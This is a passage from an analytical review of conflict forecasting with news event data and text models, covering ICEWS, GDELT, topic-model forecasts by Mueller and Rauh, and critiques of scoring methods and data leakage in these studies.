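The simplest remedy is to read more sources. Local newspapers have added many incidents, for example in Pakistan and Indonesia. But Demarest and Langer warn that even large archives do not hold every media report, and that owners or governments may control local papers. Öberg adds that local outlets are more likely to favour one side. Adding sources also creates the false trend in the table above unless researchers apply them to earlier years too.

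Another approach is to model the reporting as well as the violence. Stundal and colleagues describe an earlier study of Colombia in which Bagozzi and colleagues did this, estimating one equation for whether violence occurred and another for whether a dataset recorded it. UCDP and ICEWS missed events for similar reasons, and the model using ICEWS predicted the independent records at least as well as the models using UCDP. But many conditions, such as rugged terrain, may affect both the fighting and the reporting, and separating the two effects then depends on assumptions that only an independent record can test.

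Live forecasts also have to rely on incomplete recent data. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every week from June 2024 to June 2025. For the week of 17 June 2024, the first download showed 445 events and the December version showed 870. More than half of all events entered the database within two weeks, but others took months. Events with more deaths were added sooner, and events in countries with restrictive governments were added later. If a model treated the first figure as final, violence would appear to fall by about half in the latest week. Tests on past data normally use the completed figures, so they do not include this error.

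Epidemiologists corrected for the same delay in COVID-19 case counts by nowcasting, which estimates the current total from the usual pattern of late reports. If half of a country's events are normally in the database after a week, a first count of 445 suggests a total of about 890. But doubling the death count as well would overstate it, because the deadliest events tend to be recorded first. Razakason and colleagues also found that the delays differ considerably between countries, so a single correction for all of Africa would be wrong for many of them. Their estimates could be used for a nowcast, but the study does not produce one.

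## Tests of forecasts built on event counts

Event counts contain false records, duplicates and gaps, but they can still be useful for forecasting if they rise before violence does. To test this, researchers build a model from some years of counts and check its forecasts on cases the model has not seen. Most teams that did this reported high scores. How meaningful those scores are depends on what each team was forecasting and which simpler forecast it used for comparison.

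### ICEWS and the 80% pass mark

According to Parus Analytics, ICEWS had a budget of $40 million for 2007 to 2011 and aimed to forecast instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with an accuracy of 70% to 80%. Sean O'Brien, who ran the programme at DARPA, described its first phase in a 2010 article. ICEWS became known for an accuracy of about 80%, and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, advertised an "aggregate forecast accuracy of more than 80 percent".

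The figure began as the pass mark in a contest described in slides by O'Brien (2008), *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) Computational Social Science Experimental Proving Ground*. Teams received data on 29 countries for 1998 to 2004 and had to forecast events in 2005 and 2006, for which DARPA had held back the data. For each country and quarter, they gave the probability, six months ahead, of five kinds of trouble: rebellion (groups seeking autonomy), insurgency (groups trying to overthrow the government), ethnic or religious violence, domestic political crisis and international crisis. They also forecast how intense the country's worst conflict would be, on a scale from 0 to 4. To pass, a team needed accuracy above 80%, recall of 80% and precision of 70%.

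The recall requirement was sensible, because a model that always forecast peace would have failed it. Other rules were more generous. O'Brien scored only each team's best three of the five kinds of trouble. A probability of at least two-thirds counted as a yes, one of at most one-third counted as a no, and anything in between counted as no forecast. In his example, the forecast risk of insurgency in Bangladesh was 17% for the last quarter of 2005, over 99% for the next quarter, 45% for the one after, which counted as no forecast, and then 17% again. Leaving out the cases where a model is unsure usually raises its score.

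Only the Lockheed Martin team passed. It had combined models from several universities, including statistical models by Schrodt and Ward and computer simulations of how people in a country react to one another. The combined system cleared the marks for conflict intensity, rebellion, insurgency and ethnic or religious violence, but not for domestic or international crises. (Schrodt (2010), in *Automated Production of High-Volume, Near-Real-Time Political Event Data*, wrote that the models had passed on five indicators, which seems to be a looser description of the same result.)

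A more serious weakness is that the teams had to forecast whether a country would have an insurgency in a given quarter, so an insurgency that lasted for years counted again every quarter. Suppose that seven of the 29 countries have an insurgency throughout 2005 and 2006, and that one breaks out in an eighth country at the start of 2006 and lasts the year. That makes 60 country-quarters with an insurgency out of 232. A forecaster who names only the first seven countries every quarter passes easily, with 98% accuracy, 93% recall and 100% precision, but misses the only outbreak. Real conflicts in the region were presumably less steady, since most teams failed, but a pass is still weak evidence that a system can warn of new violence.

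The result also does not show how much event counts contributed. The teams had about 100 other sources on economies, leaders and populations, and the pass marks applied to the whole system. Parus Analytics calls event data the core method for accurate forecasts. That may be right, but testing it would require running the same models with and without the counts.

In 2011 *Wired* criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring. Ward's group replied, in Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), that the project covered only Asia at the time. Supporters cite Paraguay, whose parliament removed the president in June 2012. According to AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, ICEWS had flagged a possible domestic political crisis there three months earlier. That category is broad enough to include disruptive strikes, and it is one of the two on which the winning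 system had fallen short in 2008. One success is weak evidence of precision unless someone also counts the other countries that ICEWS flagged that spring.

### Monthly events against slow variables

Ward's group, by then at Duke University, also published its own ICEWS models. In *Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2012) forecast the same five outcomes for the same 29 countries each month, three months ahead. Their models combined event counts with slower-changing variables such as income, elections and the number of ethnic groups excluded from power. On data set aside for testing, the AUC ranged from 0.92 for ethnic violence to 0.98 for international crises.

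Ward and colleagues pointed out a problem with their own test: if researchers adjust a model until it does well on the data they set aside, those data no longer provide an independent check. They called this "second-order over-fitting" and tried the insurgency model on the first three months of 2011, for which the data arrived after they had finished. The model gave the highest risks to India and the Philippines, which both had long-running Maoist insurgencies. It also gave high risks to Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia, which had some insurgent incidents but no insurgency by the project's definition, and to Nepal, which had neither. The model missed only Cambodia, where the database recorded a single event in February. Ward and colleagues think the software miscoded a border clash with Thailand. Apart from that doubtful record, the new data contained no outbreak, so the test mainly confirmed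 that existing insurgencies continue.

The group's best-known test came a year later and covered most of the world. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) first examined how well slow-changing variables predict civil war on their own. They used a famous 2003 model by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin, which relies on factors such as income, population, mountainous terrain and oil exports. From each country's estimated risk for 1999, they forecast onsets for 2000 to 2009. The AUC was 0.65. At a cutoff of 10%, the forecasts correctly predicted 15 of the 40 onsets and raised 245 false alarms, a precision of about 6%.

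This was a harsh test of the older model. Ward and colleagues turned the 1999 risk into the chance of at least one onset since 1999, which grows each year, but scored it against onsets in each single year. That explains why the forecasts add up to 81 onsets, twice the true number. Ten years at the 2000 forecast of 1.9 onsets would give 19, which is too few. Ward and colleagues also reset the risk after each onset. Nigeria's rose from 15% for 2000 to 54% for 2004, when an onset occurred, and fell back to 15% for 2005, whereas the conflict trap implies that risk rises after an onset.

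Ward and colleagues then built their own model from monthly data for 1997 to 2011. It used counts of high-intensity events between a government and its opponents, such as protests, fighting and killings, and of low-intensity events, such as demands and threats. It also included events in neighbouring countries and slow-changing variables such as child mortality and the share of the population excluded from power. The model forecast, up to six months ahead, whether UCDP would record a conflict in a given country and month. On 2,067 country-months not used to fit the model, the AUC was 0.98. At a cutoff of 50%, it correctly flagged 199 of the 286 conflict months and gave 33 false alarms.

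The two models forecast different things, so the gap between 0.98 and 0.65 does not show that event counts transform forecasting. The older model forecast conflict onsets up to ten years ahead from the conditions of 1999, while the new one forecast the presence of conflict within months from recent data. Four new conflicts began during the test period, and the new model forecast them far less well than its AUC would suggest.

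| Country | Start of conflict | Forecast risk for the month before | Forecast risk for the starting month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 25% | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 10% | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.043% | 0.044% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.038% | 0.037% |

At the 50% cutoff, the model missed all four onsets. At 5%, it would have flagged Senegal and Nigeria, but with 163 false alarms across the test. The forecast probability for Syria in October was about one in 2,700, although Syrians had been protesting since March. Ward and colleagues published this table themselves and wrote that the model performed worse on these onsets than its overall scores suggest.

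### Leetaru's dissertation

In his dissertation, *Can We Forecast Conflict?* (2013), Leetaru tried to forecast event counts from the words of the news. He collected 4.7 million articles, about 1.3 billion words, that Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and Xinhua had published over some thirty years. He ran TABARI on the full text and obtained 29 million events in more than 300 CAMEO categories. He stressed that one person with an ordinary desktop computer could do all of this.

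For the forecasts, Leetaru used a simple classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples. Roughly, it learned which words were typical of the news before periods with many events, and then labelled a new period by the words in its news. He started with Xinhua's coverage and events in Egypt, then tried other news agencies, countries and types of event, and weekly as well as daily forecasts.

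Leetaru reports that the classifier could return "potentially actionable forecasts" and show which news topics they were based on. The weight this finding deserves depends partly on how many versions he tried.

The best of many results tends to overstate a method's accuracy. Suppose someone tests 40 models on 100 weeks each, and every model has a true accuracy of 60%. The best model would score about 70% by chance alone. A fair estimate would require testing that model again on new weeks.

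Diplomacy is probably easier to forecast from the news than conflict, because governments announce summits and visits in advance, whereas riots are not reliably announced.

A model of this kind may also fail when applied to another country or news agency, because it can learn local words, such as the names of politicians and towns, or one agency's phrasing. That would limit the method where early warning is most valuable, in countries that have been peaceful for decades. Such countries offer few examples of conflict to learn from, and a model trained elsewhere might not work there.

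The predictor and the outcome came from the same three news agencies, so an agency sending more reporters to Cairo one week could change both. The design is still much better than that of *Culturomics 2.0*, because a classifier has to label quiet periods as well as busy ones. Leetaru concluded that even rudimentary models "may have significant forecasting potential".

### Afghan districts and a peace index

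Jay Yonamine, who had worked with Schrodt, forecast monthly violence in Afghan districts in *Predicting Future Levels of Violence in Afghanistan Districts Using GDELT* (2013). His time-series models, which extend the patterns in past values, beat a simple no-change forecast, a baseline that few studies of event counts include. But he measured violence by the number of conflict records in GDELT, not by an independent count of attacks. The models therefore forecast how much fighting GDELT would record in each district, and GDELT's errors in locating events are largest at this local scale.

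*Understanding peace through the world news* (Voukelatou, Miliou and colleagues, 2022) forecasts the Global Peace Index, which is not derived from GDELT. The index scores 163 countries each year from 1 (most peaceful) to 5, using 23 indicators that range from deaths in conflict to arms imports. The researchers trained a separate model for each country on six years of monthly GDELT counts, covering 87 types of event on average, and then forecast the index one to six months ahead.

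The forecasts were very close for some countries. One month ahead, the average error was 0.6% for the United Kingdom and 1.2% for the United States, but 5.1% for Yemen, where it rose to 8.0% at six months. In several countries, including Estonia, Mongolia and Romania, the forecasts tended to move in the opposite direction from the index.

Small errors are easy to achieve here because the index barely moves. In the year Yemen's civil war began, its score rose from 2.735 to 2.84, or less than 4%. A forecast that repeated the previous score all year would have been wrong by less than 4% even in that year, whereas the model's average error for Yemen over the whole test was larger. Voukelatou and colleagues did not compare their models with forecasts from past values. They said the comparison would be meaningless because they had created the monthly figures by drawing a straight line from each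 March to the next.

The straight lines also mean that the model trains on figures that depend on the score it is meant to forecast. The first training period ends in February 2014, and the first forecast is for March 2014. But the training values for April 2013 to February 2014 lie on a line that ends at the March 2014 score, which a forecaster working in February 2014 would not have had.

The study gives a good example of how event counts can mislead. Its largest underestimate for Saudi Arabia came in October 2018, when Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. The killing led to many reports about oil, trade and appeals to the United Nations, and GDELT's counts for "cooperate economically" and "appeal for aid" rose sharply. The model had learned to associate both with peace, so it forecast a more peaceful month.

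### Theory against a thousand counts

Forecasters who use event data have to decide what to count, because distinguishing every type of actor and act gives more than a thousand possible counts. In *Forecasting Civil Wars*, Robert Blair and Nicholas Sambanis (2020) argued that theories of how disputes escalate should guide the choice. They selected a small set of counts from ICEWS, such as demands, concessions and acts of repression between governments and their opponents. They compared the resulting model with others that used broad classes of event, Goldstein scores or all of the detailed CAMEO counts.

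Blair and Sambanis trained their models on data from 2001 to 2007 and tested them on data from 2008 to 2015. Each model was a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees. The models forecast whether a civil war would begin within the next month or six months, which is much harder to predict than whether a conflict is under way. Blair and Sambanis reported that the theory-guided model had a higher AUC than the alternatives, including a model built on country variables that change slowly.

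In *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict* (2021), Andreas Beger, Richard Morgan and Michael Ward reran Blair and Sambanis's analysis. They reported several mistakes and found that the main result depended on how Blair and Sambanis had drawn the curve used to calculate the AUC.

The test years contained only about a dozen onsets, so the share of onsets caught rises in about a dozen steps as the cutoff falls. Blair and Sambanis replaced the steps with a smooth curve, which requires an assumption about how the model's scores are distributed. With data this sparse, the area under the smooth curve can differ noticeably from the area under the steps. When Beger, Morgan and Ward used the steps, several of the supposedly theory-free models beat the theory-guided one.

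Blair and Sambanis replied in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* (2021) that the choice between the two curves was a minor and subjective technical question. They also extended the analysis and reported that their model matched or beat the alternatives on a range of other scores.

Beger, Morgan and Ward have the better case on the scoring. The area under the steps measures exactly what the AUC is meant to measure, and it requires no assumption about the scores. But neither side can conclude much from the ranking. With twelve onsets, each one accounts for a twelfth of the AUC, so a model that ranks one war last instead of first loses 0.08. For an AUC near 0.85, the margin of error is well over 0.1 in either direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all of them are tested on the same twelve wars, but the next two or three onsets could easily erase a lead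 of a few hundredths.

### When the answer leaks into the training data

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2023) found a more basic fault in other studies of civil war than the scoring problem in the smoothing dispute. The fault was data leakage, which occurs when information from the test cases reaches the model during training. The test results then overstate how well the model would forecast the real future. Their survey of earlier reviews found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

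Kapoor and Narayanan reran published analyses that predicted civil war. Of the twelve papers they found with complete code and data, four claimed that complex machine-learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method that researchers have used for decades. All four contained leakage. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

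One of the four papers, by David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), shows how this can happen. Many yearly figures on poor countries are missing, so researchers estimate them from the rest of the data. The software that Muchlinski and colleagues used for this also uses the outcome column, which records whether a war broke out. Suppose a country's arms spending is missing for two years and war broke out in the second. The software may fill in a figure typical of peaceful years for the first year and one typical of war years for the second. A random forest can then pick up this difference and appear to predict the war. Two of the other papers reused the same prepared dataset.

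The four papers relied on yearly variables such as income, population and terrain, and none used event counts or news text. Blair and Sambanis used news data, but their study is not among the four. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding is therefore not direct evidence against forecasts from news. It does weaken the argument that new algorithms had already made civil war predictable and that richer data would improve the forecasts further.

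Event data avoid the problem of missing yearly figures, but tests that use them can still include information from after the forecast date, as with the monthly peace index. This can also happen when a project recodes its archive with an updated actor dictionary. The project adds a rebel group to the dictionary once the group has become important, often because a war has started. The recoded archive then includes the group's early threats, which the software would have ignored at the time. A model tested on that archive therefore has a warning that a live forecaster would not have had.

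### What event counts add to past violence

The record of past violence is easy to obtain and predicts well, so the practical question is how much event counts improve a forecast that already uses it. Mueller and Rauh's model, which used only that record, predicted onsets well overall but did not do well on the hard ones.

In their 2013 article, Ward and colleagues chose not to compare their model with one built on past outcomes, explaining in a note that such a model cannot count as a theory of why rare conflicts begin. That is a fair reason if the aim is explanation, but an early-warning office needs the comparison, and their figures allow a rough one. The four conflicts that began during the test account for at most 24 of the 286 conflict months: ten each for Libya and Nigeria, three for Syria and one for Senegal. Almost all the others presumably belong to conflicts that were already under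 way. A forecaster who repeated the list of countries in conflict at the start of the test would have caught about 92% of the conflict months, against 70% for the model at its 50% cutoff, but would also have raised false alarms wherever a conflict ended. The model also uses information about past violence, because it estimates a separate baseline risk for each country from data going back to 1997. Some of its AUC of 0.98 must come from these baselines.

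A more direct comparison comes from Herlé (2023), *Catching the trigger?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology written with the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. It covers disputes between states from 1995 to 2014, including threats and displays of force as well as fighting. The basic model had 11 slowly changing variables, such as whether two states share a border, whether they are rivals and how long they have been at peace. The full model added 268 monthly ICEWS counts for each pair of states.

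Adding event counts did not improve predictions of whether a dispute was present. The AUC was 0.992 without them and 0.986 with them. Both figures are probably too high, because Herlé seems to have split the months between training and test data at random. Months from the same dispute could then fall in both sets, so the model could be tested on disputes it had been trained on. The results for predicting the onset of a dispute are mixed.

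| Score for dispute onsets (random forest) | Slow variables only | With event counts added |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Average precision (area under the precision-recall curve) | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| F2 (combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall) | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Herlé gave most weight to F2 and concluded that event counts do not help. But F2 depends on a cutoff, which Herlé left at 50%. The rise in AUC suggests that the counts helped the model rank onsets somewhat higher, while the fall in F2 suggests that fewer onsets had a predicted probability of at least 50%. A lower cutoff might have recovered some of the loss in F2. The gain in average precision is too small to matter.

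Neither model would be usable as a warning system. Herlé kept about one onset for every 11 other months, so that the models had enough onsets to learn from, and tested them on the same mixture. About half of the alarms from the best model with event counts were right there. The real data have about 5,000 other months for every onset, and probably fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

The counts that noticeably affect these models' forecasts are mostly counts of violence. In Herlé's model for the presence of a dispute, the three highest-ranked counts were fights with small arms, unconventional violence and the use of conventional military force. In the 2013 model by Ward and colleagues, high-intensity events had nearly twice the effect of demands and threats. Counts of fighting record past violence, so they partly measure the conflict trap again, this time through the news. Before a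 hard onset there is little or no fighting to count. The clearest such cases in the 2013 test were Libya and Syria, and the forecast probability for each stayed below one in 2,000.

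## Tests of forecasts built on the full text of news

Event counts cover only the acts listed in a coding scheme, and few of those acts may happen before a first outbreak of conflict. Some researchers therefore forecast from the words of the articles instead. They expect the news to change before a war in ways that nobody would think to list, such as less coverage of trade.

### Counting the words of tension

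Chadefaux (2014), a political scientist who had welcomed Leetaru's 2011 paper, ran an early test in *Early warning signals for war in the news*. He built a weekly risk index from about a century of newspaper articles. For each country and week, he counted the articles that mentioned the country together with words that suggest tension, such as "crisis" or "conflict". The index covered 166 countries, and he tested it on all wars within and between countries since 1900.

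Thomas Chadefaux found that the number of conflict-related news items rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, he could forecast the start of a war within the next few months with up to 85% confidence. The warning signs appeared more than a year before wars between states and about six months before civil wars.

Old newspapers are useful for testing forecasts because they record what people thought before anyone knew the outcome, whereas a historian who rates the tension in Europe in July 1914 knows that war broke out in August. Counts from these newspapers also go back much further than GDELT, so they cover many more wars between states, which have been too rare in recent decades for most models to learn from.

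However, it is hard to tell from the 85% figure how many alarms were false. If 200 wars each had 13 weeks of correct warning in two countries, those warnings would cover 5,200 country-weeks. That is about 1% of the total, assuming the average country was independent for half of the period. At that base rate, most alarms could be false even if the index rose before most wars.

Chadefaux also had to choose the words. A list chosen this way picks up financial crises as readily as military ones, and it misses any sign of danger its author did not think of.

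### From articles to topics

Instead of choosing words themselves, Mueller and Rauh (2018), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a topic model, which sorts the words of many texts into themes and measures each theme's share. They applied it to about 700,000 newspaper articles and forecast each year whether a conflict with at least 25 deaths would begin. Their regressions used only changes within a country. If violence usually makes up 30% of the news about one country and 5% of the news about another, a share of 15% is a calm spell in the first but a warning in the second. Using only changes prevents a model from scoring well merely for predicting conflict in countries that are always dangerous.

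This approach treats each country's average risk as permanent, although countries move into and out of the conflict trap. In their later paper on hard onsets, Mueller and Rauh replaced the fixed average with the number of months since a country's last violence. They also moved from yearly to monthly forecasts and collected more than four million articles. The public forecasting service conflictforecast.org grew out of this work.

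The service that Mueller and colleagues describe collects articles from 1989 onward whose title or opening paragraph names a country or its capital, and assigns each one to that country and month. A program removes punctuation, common words, and any term that appears in at least half of the articles or in fewer than 200.

The topic model, a version of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each article as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word. If an article is 60% about legal proceedings, a topic in which "arrest" makes up 3% of the words, and 40% about politics, in which it makes up 0.2%, the model predicts that "arrest" will make up about 1.9% of the article. The computer finds the 15 topics, and the mixture for each article, that best fit the words in the articles.

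Nobody chooses the topics in advance. Mueller and colleagues label them afterwards as, for example, "economy", "sports", "family life" and "conflict zones", and the labels don't affect the forecasts. The model would probably assign the invented report about the students in Kano mostly to "legal proceedings", whose leading words include "arrest" and "police", and partly to "rights", which includes "protest".

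The computer re-estimates the topics each month, so they adapt without anyone editing a dictionary. Between January and April 2020, for example, "virus" and "quarantine" became prominent in the health topic. But a topic can combine words from different subjects. By 2023 the leading words of the health topic included "communist party" and "leaders" as well as "pandemic", so an article about a party congress may count partly as health news.

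The service needs topics because, with several hundred thousand different terms and only 2,112 conflict onsets in Mueller and Rauh's data, some terms will have appeared before wars purely by chance. Using fewer topics also makes them more general. In the 2019 version of their paper, Mueller and Rauh found that models with 30 or 50 topics tend to produce some that are specific to particular countries or situations. Their 2021 model had 30, among them "China", "Russia" and "India-Pakistan". Such topics can help a model identify a country rather than detect a change in its news.

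### From topics to a probability

The service averages the topic shares of all the articles about a country in a month. It then smooths the averages, because they fluctuate from month to month:

smoothed share in month T = Σ 0.8^(T−t) · w(t) · x(t) ÷ Σ 0.8^(T−t) · w(t)

Here x(t) is the topic's share in month t, w(t) is the number of terms written about the country that month, and the sums run over all months up to T. News from month T has a weight of 1, news from the month before has a weight of 0.8, and news from a year before has a weight of about 0.07. Mueller and Rauh call the choice of 0.8 arbitrary.

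Suppose the economy has always made up 10% of the news about a country, and then a month passes with no economic news. If the volume of news is normal, the smoothed share falls to 8%. If a crisis has produced five times the normal volume, it falls to 4.4%. The smoothing therefore dampens changes more in a quiet month than in a month with a sudden flood of reports.

A random forest turns the smoothed shares into a probability. Each of its decision trees sorts country-months by a series of yes-or-no questions. In a simplified example from Mueller and Rauh, the first question is whether the smoothed share of news about international relations is below about 10%. Violence broke out in the next month in 4.1% of cases below that threshold and 1.9% of cases above it. Their full model had 400 trees, each up to eight questions deep.

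The service publishes forecasts from two models. The text model uses the topic shares, the amount of news and the country's population. The combined model adds the number of months since the last death, the last armed conflict and the last civil war, as well as deaths per head over several past periods of up to ten years.

Every month the service retrains the forest on the latest data. For a 12-month forecast made in January 2020, it can use only cases up to January 2019, because the outcomes of later cases are not yet known. Mueller and Rauh also estimated a separate topic model for each month of their test, so that articles from 2020 could not influence the topics used in a forecast for 2010. This took about two weeks of computing.

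Mueller and colleagues chose the settings of the public service's random forest by looking for the best AUC in the first half of the 2010s, then included those years in the overall test scores. This probably made the scores too high, but likely only by a little, since the yearly AUC did not fall in later years.

### Why less business news can be a warning

Mueller and Rauh found that in the month before a hard onset, the news about a country contains almost twice as much about terrorism as in peaceful months, and less about the economy, trade, transport and international relations. In the 2019 version of their paper, they reported that topics unrelated to violence, such as justice, diplomacy and daily life, become more important for forecasting hard onsets.

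Part of the explanation is that the shares have to add up to 100%. Suppose a country gets 1,000 words of news a month, 200 of them about the economy. If unrest adds 500 words, the economy's share falls from 20% to 13%, although the amount of economic news hasn't changed. In that case the fall adds no information beyond the rise in news about unrest.

The share can also fall because business itself slows down. If a foreign company postpones a pipeline or a minister does not make the usual trade visit, journalists have less to report. Event data capture this poorly because a database normally has no row for a visit that did not take place.

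Economic news can also help distinguish a lasting peace from a fragile one. In Angola, news of violence fell sharply after the 2002 ceasefire, but economic news took a few years to return. The random forest uses economic topics mostly in the lower branches of its trees, after sorting countries by their history of violence. At that stage, a growing share of news about trade or finance lowers the forecast risk of conflict for a recovering country, which reduces false alarms.

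A less impressive explanation is that stable countries attract more business news. Brazil gets plenty of it and Iraq almost none. The forest uses the level of each share, not its change, so it can learn that countries like Brazil are safer than countries like Iraq without detecting any new tension. Mueller and Rauh partly answer this by reporting that many of the differences remain when they compare each country only with itself.

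### Where the text helps

Mueller and Rauh tested their models on forecasts for February 2005 to August 2020. The table gives the AUCs. Here, a hard onset is one that follows ten years without the type of violence listed in the first column.

| Forecast | Onsets scored | Text only | History only | Text and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any death, next month | All | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Any death, next month | Hard | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
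| Any death, within 3 months | All | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Any death, within 3 months | Hard | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Any death, within 12 months | All | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Any death, within 12 months | Hard | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| At least 50 deaths, next month | All | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| At least 50 deaths, next month | Hard | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Adding text to the history of violence does not improve forecasts over all onsets. Text is most useful for forecasting the first death after a long peace one month ahead, where the combined model's score of 0.79 comes entirely from the news. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.72 to 0.86 for text and 0.44 to 0.63 for history, so they do not overlap. Text becomes the better predictor once a country has gone about 30 months without a death.

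Text's advantage shrinks as the warning time grows, which matters because a government can do little with a month's notice. For a first death within a year, forecasts from text score 0.73 and those from history 0.62, and the intervals overlap.

The advantage also disappears for larger outbreaks. A country that has gone ten years without a month with 50 deaths may still have had many smaller attacks, which are a strong predictor of worse violence. A history model that includes the latest death count therefore reaches 0.83 in hard cases, slightly better than text. Combining the two raises the score to 0.86, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

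The threshold for armed conflict helps to explain the public service's higher scores. On hard onsets of armed conflict within 12 months, defined here as those after more than five years of peace, text alone has an AUC of 0.79 to 0.83 and the combined model has 0.84 to 0.86. These figures are above the 0.71 to 0.73 in the table for a first death within a year, but they do not show that the news has become more informative. A country could stay below the threshold for years and still have political killings that the history variables record.

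The narrow ranges probably understate the uncertainty too. In a 12-month forecast, one war can produce up to twelve consecutive country-months that count as correct warnings. Mueller and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling these country-months at random, which seems to treat them as independent. In their earlier 12-month test, Mueller and Rauh counted each outbreak once, and the interval for the combined model on hard onsets ran from 0.60 to 0.81.

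Precision remains the main limitation. For hard onsets of armed conflict, the combined model's precision and recall are both about 20% at one cutoff. If 50 country-months precede such an onset, the model flags about ten of them, misses about 40 and raises about 40 false alarms.

At the strictest cutoffs, the text model can beat the combined model on hard onsets. The combined model starts from a country's history, which keeps its estimate low for a long-peaceful country whatever the news contains, while the text model reacts more strongly to the news. Mueller and colleagues recommend the combined model for average performance but suggest also consulting the text model for unexpected outbreaks.

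In their forecasts of how deadly a conflict will be, that sensitivity comes with many more errors. They sorted average deaths per head into bands and predicted whether a country would move to a higher or lower band in the next three months. The text model correctly classified 82% of the 1,345 escalations and the combined model 71%, a difference of about 150 cases. But the text model was also wrong in 48% of the 21,344 cases without a change of band, against 13% for the combined model, a difference of roughly 7,500 cases.

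Mueller and colleagues also compared the combined model with a baseline that assumes no change. The model had the smaller error over the whole sample. Its error was about half the baseline's for medium levels of violence, 11% lower for the most violent cases and nearly four times larger where there was little or no violence. These comparisons by level of violence somewhat overstate the model's performance, because they group the cases by what happened afterwards. Any forecast that tends to be high will do well in the cases that turned out violent and badly in the others.

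The models are better at recognising safety. In the 2021 test, the 10,000 country-months with the lowest forecast risk contained only nine onsets.

### Choices that could have changed the result

Mueller and Rauh published results for different algorithms, sets of predictors and numbers of topics, which helps to show whether their findings depend on one lucky combination. The text model's AUC for a first death after ten years of peace was 0.78 with 7 topics and 0.79 with 15 or 30.

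The choice of algorithm made more difference. On the same hard cases, with text and history together, the random forest scored 0.79, a standard regression method 0.64 and a neural network 0.54. Mueller and Rauh explain that trees can use the news differently depending on a country's history, whereas a simple regression gives each topic the same weight everywhere. Another tree-based method, AdaBoost, scored 0.81, but nearly all its probabilities lay between 0.4 and 0.5, so they can't be used to judge how large the risk is. The result therefore holds for tree-based methods but not for every algorithm.

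They also tested whether the news is only a proxy for slow-changing facts about a country. A model with child mortality, political institutions and conflicts in neighbouring countries reached 0.69 on hard cases, where text reached 0.82. A model based on the prices of 60 commodities reached 0.66, and text reached 0.77 on the same cases. Adding either set of variables to text and history did not improve the forecasts.

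### Few sources and censored news

The service's corpus is large but comes mostly from one source. BBC Monitoring, which Leetaru also used, supplied 3.6 million of the 5.1 million articles in the 2023 version of the topic model. The rest come from the Associated Press, the *New York Times*, the *Economist* and LatinNews, a specialist service that Mueller and Rauh added because BBC Monitoring concentrates on Asia and Africa. Some small countries have very little text to analyse. In the 2021 data, the text for one country in one month was only five words long.

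Changes at a single large source can affect the whole corpus. Around 2000, BBC Monitoring began putting country names at the start of its headlines, so the search found more of its articles. Mueller and Rauh argue that this did not shift the topic shares.

However, the number of words is also a predictor. It ranked sixth in importance in the 2021 combined model, behind three measures of past violence and two of terrorism news, and ahead of every other topic. It partly reflects where reporters work, and UCDP also relies on BBC Monitoring. As in the phone mast example, part of the text model's skill may therefore come from predicting where journalists will report killings, and the tests do not separate this from predicting where killings will happen.

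Censorship is harder to assess. Mueller and colleagues accept that it biases the news, but say their earlier work found no obvious failure on hard onsets. This is limited reassurance because hard onsets are rare, and killings that a censor keeps out of the news may never reach UCDP, in which case nobody would count them as missed.

The accuracy of forecasts from news seems to vary considerably between countries. Nemkova and Albert's *Agentic Multilingual NLP for Conflict Forecasting from Open-Source Text Streams* reports preliminary tests on news from seven countries. The baseline F1 score for the rarer outcome ranged from 0.07 to 0.55. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A single worldwide score can hide differences this large.

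### Rebuilding the forecasts

Two recent studies help show how much forecasts depend on the topic model and on the news itself. Walterskirchen (2026), in *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning*, compared several ways of turning text into predictors on one standard forecasting task. The methods included a dictionary of conflict terms, two sentiment dictionaries (the approach closest to Leetaru's tone scores), a method that places texts on a scale according to their words, topic models, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. He concluded that the choice should depend on which texts and other predictors a forecaster has.

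In his master's thesis, *Beyond Closed Doors*, Zakotianskyi (2025) asked whether open tools and public data could match conflictforecast.org. The site's operators had shared only part of their data, from 2010 onward, and had released no new code since 2022, so he rebuilt their history variables from UCDP records going back to 1989. He then forecast armed conflict within 12 months for 2018 to 2023 and compared the areas under the precision-recall curves.

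For all onsets, conflictforecast.org's combined model scored 0.729. Zakotianskyi's best model without news scored 0.728, and his best model with the public news topics scored 0.732. Scores varied by about 0.07 from year to year, so these differences are too small to be meaningful. This agrees with Mueller and Rauh's finding that news adds nothing when a test covers all onsets.

For hard onsets, the service's combined model scored 0.236 and its text model 0.154. Zakotianskyi's best history-only model scored 0.218, and his main model with news scored 0.212. The service's own history-only model scored higher than 0.212, so adding text to history raised the service's score by less than 0.024. In these years, history predicted hard onsets better than news did, much as it did for outbreaks of 50 deaths in the 2021 test.

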